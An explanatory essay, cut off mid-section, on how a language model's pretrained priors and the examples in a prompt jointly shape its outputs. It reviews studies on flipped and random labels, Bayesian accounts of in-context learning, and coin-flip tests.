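# How far pretrained priors and in-context examples each shape what a prompted language model does

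## What the model brings to a prompt and what examples add

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. People use one by writing a prompt, which is the text they want continued. The result depends on what the model learned in training and on the prompt, which often includes a few worked examples of the task. Researchers have argued since 2020 about how much each contributes. If the model already gained the ability in training, the examples do little more than show it which ability to use; otherwise, they have to teach it some of the task.

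### What training leaves behind

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes p(next token | text so far), the probability of each possible next token given the text before it. During training on an enormous amount of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

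The debate about examples began with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI built in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a more selective set of web pages, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia. About 93% of the words were English.

Training gives a model expectations about what text comes next. After "the soup was cold and the service was", the word "terrible" is more likely than "superb", because people write reviews that way. A model's *prior* is what it expects, from its training, before it has read any examples in the prompt. The prior covers facts, grammar and the meanings of words. It also covers the usual shape of documents, which causes a surprising amount of trouble. *Postraining I*, Hewitt's lecture note for a course at Columbia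 University, uses the question "What year was Columbia University founded?" as an example. The training text surely included the answer, 1754, but on the web a question like this often sits in a list of questions, so a likely continuation is another question, about Princeton.

That is how a *base model* behaves, meaning a model trained only to predict text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model with further training to follow requests and behave as an assistant, and the chatbots most people meet are of this kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into one, InstructGPT:

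1. Hired contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. OpenAI trained the first model again, using the second model's scores as a reward.

All this training changes the weights, so it also changes the prior. For an instruction-tuned model, the most likely continuation of a question is an answer.

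### Prompts with and without examples

There is a cheaper way to get the date out of a base model. Hewitt puts one line in front of the question: "What year was Harvard founded? 1640." Now the text has a pattern in which a year follows each question, and another question about Princeton becomes a poor guess. (Harvard actually dates from 1636. The line can still do its job, since it is there to show what kind of thing comes next.)

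An *in-context example* is an input with its desired output, placed in the prompt. Without examples, the model computes p(y | x), the probability of an output y given the input x. With k examples, it computes p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x), which is the same calculation on a longer text. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect on later prompts that leave them out. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, and its effects stay in the weights.

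A *zero-shot* prompt contains no examples, though it may contain an instruction. A *few-shot* prompt contains a handful, but the boundary is loose. Brown and colleagues used the term for 10 to 100 examples, which was as many as GPT-3 could usually fit into the 2,048 tokens it could read at once. Later models could read far more, which made room for the *many-shot* prompt, with hundreds of examples or more. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a model specially trained for such prompts kept rising as the number of examples grew from 8 to 1,024.

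### One task, three sets of labels

Suppose someone wants to sort restaurant reviews by whether the customer was happy. The prompt shows four labeled reviews, then a fifth without a label. The three versions of the prompt below differ only in their labels.

| Review | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dumplings were perfect and we ordered a second plate. | positive | negative | bar |
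| Cold soup, and the waiter argued about the bill. | negative | positive | foo |
| Best lamb I have had in years. | positive | negative | bar |
| We waited an hour and left hungry. | negative | positive | foo |
| The fish was fresh and the staff were kind. | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer that fits the examples* | positive | negative | bar |
| *Answer that fits the prior* | positive | positive | no preference |

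With natural labels, the prior and the examples lead to the same answer. The model will probably answer "positive", but we can't tell from that whether the examples had any effect, because a model that ignored all four labels and relied on the ordinary meaning of "positive" would do just as well.

Flipped labels put the model's prior in conflict with the examples. An answer of "positive" now means the model followed its prior, and "negative" means it followed the examples. Arbitrary labels remove the conflict, but they also remove the prior's help. Nothing in ordinary English connects fresh fish with "bar", so a model can reliably get this right only by learning the connection from the prompt.

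Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested natural and arbitrary labels on seven classification tasks, including sentiment, question type and hate speech. They also tested flipped labels on every task except question type, which has six possible labels. They flipped the labels in the prompt but not in the answer key, so on a two-way task a model that follows its examples scores below 50%. A model that gets 80% with natural labels and then follows the flipped ones perfectly should score 20%. A score that stays near 80% means the examples had no effect. A score of about 50% means the model no longer follows its prior but hasn't adopted the flipped labels either. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) makes much the same comparison on other models, but calls natural labels "default"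 and arbitrary labels "replacement".

A model given arbitrary labels can still draw on everything it learned in training about restaurants and complaints. It lacks only the link from "happy customer" to "bar". Its neutrality between the two labels is also only approximate. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a bias towards frequent words can affect few-shot results, so a model might slightly favour "foo" or "bar" for reasons unrelated to food. Swapping the two words in half the runs is a simple guard against this.

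### Learning a task or locating it

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", by Brown and colleagues, describes a process it calls *in-context learning*, in which training slowly builds up a broad set of skills and the model then quickly adapts to the task within a single prompt. The largest GPT-3's scores fitted this account. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. With the same numbers of examples, translation from French to English improved much more, from 21.2 to 33.7 to 39.2 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

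But examples can raise a score without teaching the model the skill being tested, as GPT-3's results on LAMBADA suggest. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. Without a signal that the answer must be one word, a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are valid English. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one example in a fill-in-the-blank format, and 86.4% with several. The several examples probably raised the score by making it clearer what counted as an answer, rather than by making GPT-3 better at following a story.

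Although their title calls language models "few-shot learners", Brown and colleagues say their terms take no position on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. They expect this to vary by task. A model might well learn to unscramble words from the prompt, they suggest, but translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, made that point about translation much more forcefully. They argued that nobody learns French from ten sentence pairs, so if GPT-3 translates better after reading ten, it already had the ability and the pairs only helped to locate it. In that case, a better-worded prompt with no examples should do about as well, which is testable.

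They tested it on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to, Babbage and Curie. The original zero-shot prompt had been a question asking for the translation of a sentence, and the original few-shot prompt had joined each sentence to its translation with an equals sign. Reynolds and McDonell reran both styles, then tried two prompts of their own. The "simple colon" prompt is just the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and a colon on a new line. The "master translator" prompt introduces the translation as the flawless work of a masterful French translator. These are their BLEU scores:

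| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original style, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original style, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original style, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt containing just two language names and two colons scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in the original style. On Babbage it scored slightly lower than the ten examples, 23.5 to 25.1, although the master translator prompt beat them on both models. Examples added little once the wording was good, with ten of them raising Curie's score only from 33.3 to 33.4. Adding a single example lowered performance substantially. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 was treating the lone example as an earlier part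 of the same story, so its content leaked into the translation.

The weakness of this comparison is its baseline. Reynolds and McDonell took Babbage and Curie to be the GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights, but they were probably smaller. The research group EleutherAI ran OpenAI's commercial models on standard tests and matched the scores against the published ones, which put Babbage at about 1.3 billion and Curie at about 6.7 billion. For the 6.7-billion model, OpenAI had published BLEU scores of 15.5 with no examples, 31.6 with one and 36.4 with 64. So Curie with the colon prompt and no examples (33.3) beats the published one-example score for its likely size. But the rerun of that one-example test scored only 24.1. Something had lowered the score, perhaps a change in OpenAI's service or an unknown setting, as Reynolds and McDonell suggest, so the ten-example score of 27.9 is probably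 too low to be a fair baseline. The published score with 64 examples is higher than every score in the table.

Most of the improvement in translation does seem to come from locating an ability the model already had, though the source of the last few points is unknown. Translation was also the easiest case for the argument, since everyone already agreed that the ability came from training. The restaurant reviews with arbitrary labels are a much harder case. Clever wording can get a model to judge whether a customer was happy, but no wording will get it to call a happy customer "bar" unless the prompt states that rule or shows it. Two terms distinguish these possibilities. *Task recognition* is using examples to identify a task the model can already do. *Task learning* is using examples to acquire an input-to-output rule that the model did not already favour.

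### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when GPT-3 failed at zero-shot translation with the original prompt, it often wrote another sentence in French or a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in, rather than a bad translation. They suspected that excluding these cases would bring the scores for 0 and 64 examples much closer together, but they did not calculate the adjusted scores.

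One French sentence can reasonably follow another. As Reynolds and McDonell put it, the model's probabilities cover the ways *any* person could continue the text, and plenty of people who write a French sentence go on in French. So whether a person might plausibly have written an output there is a separate question from whether it is what the user wanted.

An output can make sense without being useful to the user, and vice versa. Given only the review about the fresh fish, with no examples or instruction, a base model may well continue by describing the dessert. That continuation makes sense but is useless to someone sorting reviews. With flipped labels, the user's own examples call for the answer "negative" for a happy customer's review, even though the word describes the customer badly. A good prior helps a model greatly in producing outputs that make sense, but it cannot determine what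 this particular user wants, because the training text came from other people with other purposes.

Ouyang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following someone's instructions helpfully and safely. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to that of plain GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%. The examples closed about 40% of the gap, measured from the 50% at which the two models would be level.

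## How a prior and examples combine: the Bayesian account and its tests

Examples with flipped labels conflict with a model's prior, so it matters how many are needed to outweigh it. Bayes' rule is the standard method in probability theory for combining an expectation with new evidence. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that language models come to behave as if they followed this rule, although nobody trains them to.

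Their argument starts from ordinary documents, which tend to follow one pattern throughout. A short biography gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers early that the text is a biography will predict the rest of it better, so training on next-token prediction favours models that infer what kind of document they are in. Xie and colleagues call the kind of document a *concept*, which corresponds to the task in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". The prompt doesn't state the task, but a text that has paired two names with nationalities will probably do it again.

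### An average over possible tasks

Let D stand for the examples in the prompt, x for the new input, y for an answer and t for a possible task. According to the Bayesian account, the model's answer is an average over tasks:

p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D, x)

The first factor is the probability of the answer y if t is the task. The second is the probability that t is the task, given everything in the prompt. On this account, the model's output probabilities come out as though it had computed this sum, but it doesn't need to carry out the sum or contain a list of tasks.

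Bayes' rule supplies the second factor. The probability of a task after reading the examples is proportional to p(t), its prior probability, times p(D | t), the probability of seeing these examples if t were the task. Take the natural rule and the flipped rule for the restaurant reviews. Dividing the expression for one by the expression for the other cancels the constant of proportionality:

p(flipped | D) / p(natural | D) = [p(flipped) / p(natural)] × [p(D | flipped) / p(D | natural)]

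If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, the last bracket is a product with one term per example. The reviews are equally likely under both rules, so only the labels affect the odds. Each term is an example's *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its label under the flipped rule divided by the probability under the natural one. The odds after reading the examples are therefore the prior odds multiplied by every example's likelihood ratio.

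As an invented example, suppose the prior odds are 999 to 1 in favour of the natural rule, and people who follow either rule write the label it calls for 95% of the time and the other label 5% of the time. A happy review marked "negative" is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely under the flipped rule as under the natural one, and so is an unhappy review marked "positive".

| Flipped examples read | Odds, flipped to natural | Probability of the flipped rule | The same, if the prior is 1,000,000 to 1 |
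|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 19 to 999 | 1.9% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 361 to 999 | 26.5% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 999 | 87.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 130,321 to 999 | 99.2% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 2,476,099 to 999 | 99.96% | 71.2% |

The flipped rule becomes the more probable one at the third example. By the averaging formula, a model that has read three flipped examples should call the happy fish review "negative" with a probability of about 84%. A prior a thousand times stronger would delay the switch to the flipped rule only until the fifth example, because each example multiplies the odds in that rule's favor by 19.

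If a model keeps answering "positive" after dozens of flipped examples, then under the formula either the prior is far stronger than a million to one or each example carries much less weight than a factor of 19. In the extreme case where the flipped rule has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

Arbitrary labels look easier to learn if we assume that they mark happiness. "Bar means happy" and "foo means happy" start out about even, so a single example should put one of them ahead by 19 to 1. Without that assumption, a model has to weigh every labeling rule that its prior allows. In the table of reviews above, for example, "bar" could just as well mark reviews that praise a dish.

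### Five concepts in a made-up language

Xie and colleagues proved that a model's top prediction approaches the right one as examples accumulate. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the model matches the statistics of its training text exactly and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts that generated that text.

Prompts also differ from ordinary documents because they join unrelated examples. A biography that says "Albert Einstein was German" would normally go on to his physics, not to Gandhi. In a post about the framework, the Stanford AI Lab describes the text inside each example as signal about the task and the unnatural joins between examples as noise. The proof holds when the signal in each example exceeds the noise. Longer examples help because they add signal without adding joins. The inputs and format provide signal as well as the labels, so even the reviews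 alone are evidence that the task involves restaurants.

Nobody can list the concepts in the web's text, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC to stand in for it. Each of its five concepts is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probability of each move. They generated 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens and trained small transformers (the design GPT-3 uses) and LSTMs (an older neural network design) on them from scratch. They then tested the networks on prompts with 0 to 64 examples.

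Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In the version with 50 different tokens, when prompts contained 64 examples of ten tokens each, a four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a sixteen-layer one 85% and the LSTM 96%. Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up and found that the network had to be trained to tell concepts apart. When they trained it on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt made no difference. Training on random sequences of tokens didn't work either, even though these contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

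It also failed on prompts from five new concepts. In GINC, then, examples led to task recognition, not task learning. The formula multiplies a term for each example, so their order should not matter, but shuffling the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The failure on new concepts is a problem for an account of real language models, which can learn some very odd rules. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges this and cites a test in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. A suggested explanation is that a concept may have parts. If the training text contains both sentiment and label swapping, a model could combine them into a rule that never appears in that text. The swapped-label rule would then have a small prior probability instead of zero, and examples could raise it.

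### Evidence that accumulates slowly

In the worked example, the fifth review counts for as much as the first. If evidence instead grew with the square root of the number of examples, the odds would change by a factor of 19^√n after n examples. The flipped rule would then become the more probable one at the 6th example if the prior odds against it were 999 to 1, and at the 23rd if they were a million to one.

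A strong prior now takes many more examples to overcome. Raising the prior odds from a thousand to one to a million to one doubles their logarithm. At full weight, that doubles the number of examples needed, from 2.3 to 4.7 before rounding up, but with the square root it quadruples the number, from 5.5 to 22.

The square root is only an illustration, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a formula of this type for real models. With N examples in the prompt that all follow an unusual rule, the log of the odds in favour of that rule is

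log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, which is negative for a rule the model disfavours, and γ is the weight of the first example. α sets how quickly the weight of later examples declines. If α is 0, every example has full weight, and if α is ½, their total weight grows with the square root of N. Turning log odds into a probability produces an S-shaped curve, so the probability stays near zero at first, rises quickly and then levels off near one. It reaches one half when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

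Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent α because earlier measurements had found that a model's predictions improve more and more slowly as examples accumulate. Bayes' rule alone, applied to examples treated as independent, would give the hundredth as much weight as the first.

The main tests of the formula used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The model read up to 128 examples answered in character, then had to say, yes or no, whether it would make a certain statement. The five characters were a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and a person who believes life has no meaning, with 1,000 questions for each. These characters suited the test because instruction-tuned models are able to answer this way but start out disinclined to.

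The experiment also varied *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal values while it processes the prompt. In the formula, steering changes the prior by adding a term proportional to the steering strength. As expected from the formula, steering towards a character moved the whole S-curve to smaller numbers of examples, and steering away moved it to larger ones.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted b, γ, α and the effect of steering separately for each combination of model and character, then compared the formula's predictions with results they had left out of the fit. The average correlation was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. It was also 0.98 for a larger Llama with 70 billion weights, which took on the characters after only a few examples. The paper's text gives these correlations but not the fitted values of α, which differ between combinations.

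In another task, the model sorted sentences from financial news into positive, neutral and negative, with the three labels rotated. The correlation was 0.96. Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more examples for this task than it did for the characters. The formula did less well on traits that the model already tended to claim, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

These correlations are impressive, but they show only that steering shifts the curve in a predictable way. Each fit left out the results for certain steering strengths, but it had already used every number of examples, from 0 to 128, at other strengths. The test therefore doesn't show that someone could use a model's behavior over the first ten examples to predict its behavior after a hundred.

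The formula also describes averages over 100 different prompts better than it describes any single prompt. It has four adjustable parameters, so it can fit many S-shaped curves, including ones with other causes. A rival explanation is that the network copies labels from similar examples, which might well produce an S-shaped curve too.

### Coins that have a right answer

The Bayesian account is hard to refute if researchers can choose the prior freely, because a suitable prior can explain almost any failure to update on the examples. A stricter test requires a problem where the correct amount of updating is known in advance.

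Coin flips are such a problem. A Bayesian can keep one count for heads and another for tails, with starting values that express the prior, and add one to the matching count after each flip. The predicted chance of heads is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. Someone with no initial preference starts both counts at 1. After six heads and four tails, the counts are 7 and 5, so the prediction is 7/12, or about 58%.

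Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked several small open models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings. Every model leaned towards heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on base models, which still gave heads roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias, and instruction-tuned models did only somewhat better. Showing actual flips worked much better. Three flips markedly improved the predictions, although even 100 didn't bring Llama-3.1-8B all the way to the right probability.

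To see how the models used the evidence, Gupta and colleagues gave them 100 flips from a coin that changed halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not match the models' predictions. Counting with a discount did, in some cases almost perfectly: before adding each new flip, multiply both counts by a number d. If d is 1, nothing fades. These were the best-fitting values:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
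|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | – |

Gupta and colleagues are too generous to several of these models when they call the discount slight and attribute most of the errors to poor priors. With a discount factor of d, all past flips together can never weigh more than 1/(1 − d) new ones. That limit is about eight flips for the base version of Llama and fewer than two for the instruction-tuned version, so neither accumulates much evidence. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning makes models forget faster. It did for Llama and Gemma, but the tuned version of Mistral forgot more slowly than the base version.

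However, the forgetting can be justified because the coin did change, and anyone who suspected this would be right to rely on recent flips. So this test can't distinguish a model that counts flips badly from one that counts them well but whose predictions allow for the coin changing.

In the discounted version, the prior also fades along with the old flips, whereas in Bigelow and colleagues' formula it keeps its full weight and the examples have to build up enough evidence to outweigh it. The two studies fitted their formulas to very different tasks, and neither tried the other's.

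### Predictions that drift

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models have a property that every Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior, so they did not need to fit a prior.

Suppose the person who has seen six heads and four tails, and predicts heads with probability 7/12, imagines the next flip. With probability 7/12 it comes up heads and the prediction rises to 8/13, and with probability 5/12 it comes up tails and the prediction falls to 7/13. The average prediction is (7/12 × 8/13) + (5/12 × 7/13) = 91/156 = 7/12, the same as before. Imagined flips contain no information about the coin, so on average they can't change the prediction. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a *martingale*. The property must hold for any Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant.

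A language model can simulate more flips by generating them and reading its own output. In an example from Falck and colleagues, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the other 50. If the predictions drift as the model generates patients, the answer will depend on how many it generates and in what order.

In the main coin test, the models repeatedly read 50 flips and generated either 25 or 100 more. In the shorter runs, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian reference model would produce, with GPT-4 the main exception. Drift was more common in the longer runs.

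The models did worse on other data. Given 100 numbers scattered around −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other versions of the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were short descriptions of patients who did or didn't have a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

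This seems right about exact Bayesian inference, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that models behave roughly like Bayesians when they answer one question after reading some examples. Small errors add up over long runs, as Falck and colleagues point out. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. The tests were also small and artificial, and the models dated from 2020 to 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were instruction-tuned, which may explain why they did worse on coins than the largest GPT-3.

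Passing the test would not have settled the matter either, because a forgetful counter also passes it. With a discount of 0.5, the counter halves its old counts before adding each new flip. If its current counts are 3 heads and 1 tail, it predicts heads with 75% probability. An imagined head changes the counts to 2.5 and 0.5, which raises the prediction to 83%, and an imagined tail changes them to 1.5 and 1.5, which lowers it to 50%. Weighting these two predictions by 75% and 25% gives 75% again, so the prediction does not drift on average. Yet the counter gives late flips more weight than early ones, so its answer depends on the order of the data.

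Another of Falck and colleagues' checks would detect a counter that forgets earlier flips. A Bayesian becomes more certain of the coin's bias at a known rate as flips accumulate, whereas such a counter stops becoming more certain after a few flips. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian rate.

### Where the prior comes from

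The networks in GINC were trained on only five concepts and failed on new ones. Training on a larger number of concepts changes the kind of prior a network acquires.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained on arithmetic. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. An input was eight random numbers, and the output was the sum of each number times its coefficient, plus some noise. The transformer read up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training and kept the total amount of training data fixed.

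A Bayesian could approach this with either of two priors. The first contains only the training tasks, and the Bayesian uses the examples to identify which one applies. The second allows any coefficients, which the Bayesian must estimate from the examples.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved as if they had the list of training tasks, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With many more tasks, they moved towards the open prior. The effect of more data per task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks than that, more data moved a network towards the list. With more tasks, it moved the network towards the open prior and nearly perfect results on new tasks.

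Raventós and colleagues called the second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian. The training data came from a finite list of tasks, so a network that ignored the list was less accurate on those data than it could have been. It could learn new tasks only because it departed from the best strategy for the training tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the label is open to dispute, because both behaviours follow Bayes' rule with different priors. The open question is why training produces one prior and not the other. They studied this in three settings, the simplest of which uses urns of coloured balls. A network reads a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next colour. It can memorise the urns from training and work out which one the balls came from, or it can count the colours so far and ignore which urn they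 came from.

Memorising predicts the training data better, but it requires storing every urn, so it becomes more complicated as the number of urns grows. Counting stays equally simple. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a weighing of the two strategies:

log odds of memorising = (advantage in prediction) × γN^(1−α) − (penalty for complexity)

N is now the number of training steps, and the values of γ and α are separate from those in the formula for prompts. Bigelow and colleagues later borrowed the form of this expression. The complexity of each strategy is estimated by writing it out as code and data and measuring the compressed file size.

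Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in prediction, and the network counts. That advantage grows with further training, so the network may later switch to memorising and lose its ability to handle new urns. A greater variety of urns raises the penalty and delays the switch.

With only three adjustable numbers for each setting, the formula tracked the networks' predictions closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also led Wurgaft and colleagues to disagree on one point with Raventós and colleagues, who had described a lasting move away from memorising in networks trained on a great variety of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even these networks drifted slowly towards memorising.

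All these networks were tiny, and their designers knew exactly how many tasks the training data contained. Nobody can count the tasks in a crawl of the web, so it is unclear where a language model would fall. The variety of web text is a reason to expect an open prior, one that leaves some room for rules like flipped sentiment. The model's size may work against this. Wider networks memorised more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, and larger ones needed a greater variety of tasks before they could learn new ones in those of Raventós and colleagues.

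## What the prior supplies: familiar tasks and sensible answers

Corrupting the labels in the examples is a simple way to find out how much the prior contributes to a few-shot result. If the model still answers well, its answers can't be coming from those labels.

### Sixteen examples with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels. They used six language models, ranging from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, and 26 datasets, 16 for classification (hate speech and sentiment, for example) and 10 with multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, which had their correct labels in one version and labels picked at random from the possible answers in another.

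They ran every model in two ways. The *direct* method computes the probability of each label after the input. The *channel* method puts the label first and computes the probability of the input after it. For the review about the fresh fish, the channel method compares the review's probability after "positive" with its probability after "negative".

Random labels lowered the scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models usually still did better than with no examples.

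The Bayesian account predicts something like this. On a two-way task, a correct label counts in favour of the natural rule and a wrong one counts equally against it, so random labels roughly cancel out and the prior determines the answer. But by chance, about 23% of prompts will have at least ten wrong labels out of 16. With the invented numbers from the last section (prior odds of 999 to 1 and a factor of 19 for each label), ten wrong labels and six right ones would favour the flipped rule by 130 to 1. A model with those numbers would get most answers wrong in nearly a quarter of its prompts. The real models lost far less accuracy, so either their priors were stronger or each label counted for much less.

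Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement on multiple-choice tasks that it had gained from correct examples, but its classification scores fell by nearly 10%. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of its improvement in classification and all of it in multiple choice.

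If the labels mattered so little, something else in the examples must have raised the scores. To find it, Min and colleagues started with randomly labeled prompts and removed one further feature at a time, using nine of the datasets.

| Change to the examples | What the model no longer sees | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences replace the inputs | The kind of text to expect | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
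| Random English words replace the labels | The possible answers | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs remain, or only the labels | The format of an input followed by its label | About as bad as having no examples, or worse |

To produce a label, a model needs information about which words count as answers. The channel method never has the model produce a label, so the random words barely hurt the method's performance.

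MetaICL gave the most extreme result. With the direct method, it kept 95% of its improvement in classification when the prompt consisted of random sentences from an unrelated collection, each followed by a random label. Such a prompt contains no information about the task except the possible answers and where to put them. However, MetaICL had been trained on prompts in this format, and the other models depended more on relevant inputs.

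Adding examples beyond eight barely changed performance, whether the labels were correct or random. That fits the idea that the examples mainly identify the task, since a few are enough to show the format and the short list of possible answers. If the model were learning a rule from the examples, its performance should keep improving for longer.

Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. This agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples locate an ability the model already has. But Min and colleagues thought examples were still the easiest and least ambiguous way to locate it.

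### Tasks on which wrong labels do damage

Yoo, Kim and colleagues replied within months, in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). They objected that an average over many datasets can hide large effects on some of them, and that the result depended on choices such as the channel method. They repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets, with the direct method and with plain accuracy as the measure. Then they varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line:

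accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each point of label correctness lost. Its average across the datasets was as high as 0.309. On a two-way task, replacing correct labels with random ones lowers label correctness, s, from 100 to about 50, so a slope of 0.309 means a loss of about 15 points of accuracy. That is nearly six times the average loss in Min and colleagues' classification tests, though the two studies measured performance differently.

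The slope varied widely between datasets. It was slightly negative on a few, meaning that wrong labels helped a little. It reached 0.815 on a dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum, which the model had to classify as hate speech or not. On this dataset, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels was as large as 80 points for GPT-J.

Part of that gap may come from label frequency rather than from learning a rule. One label is much more common than the other in this dataset, so making every label wrong makes the rare label more common in the prompt. A model that simply repeats the prompt's more frequent label would then do badly. To check this, Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label in the prompts for several unbalanced datasets. The slope fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a similar model with 20 billion weights.

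They found that task difficulty explained the disagreement better. Where the slope was below 0.1, the model usually struggled with the task even when the labels were correct. Random labels can't lower accuracy much when it is already close to chance. Min and colleagues mention in a footnote that three of their models, using the direct method, did no better than chance on many of the classification datasets. Their small average loss is therefore probably due in part to tasks the models couldn't do anyway.

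To ask how much of a few-shot improvement depends on the labels being right, Yoo and colleagues proposed a ratio:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

Suppose a model scores 50% without examples, 65% with random labels and 70% with correct ones. Correct labels account for 5 of the 20 points gained, a ratio of one quarter, and everything else in the examples accounts for the rest. The ratio rose when the prompt contained more examples and fell when it described the task in more detail. A detailed description already identifies the task, so the labels add less information.

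Min and colleagues were right that examples can keep much of their benefit even when their labels are wrong. But the general advice that correct labels barely matter fails for tasks the model can do when it is prompted directly, which is how most people use these models.

### Separating recognition from learning

Both studies mixed task recognition with task learning, because a prompt with natural labels allows either. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the two separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They call it task learning when the model's answer depends on which label is paired with which input, and task recognition when it doesn't.

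They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

- Random natural labels, in an ordinary prompt. The pairs are useless, so a good score has to come from task recognition.
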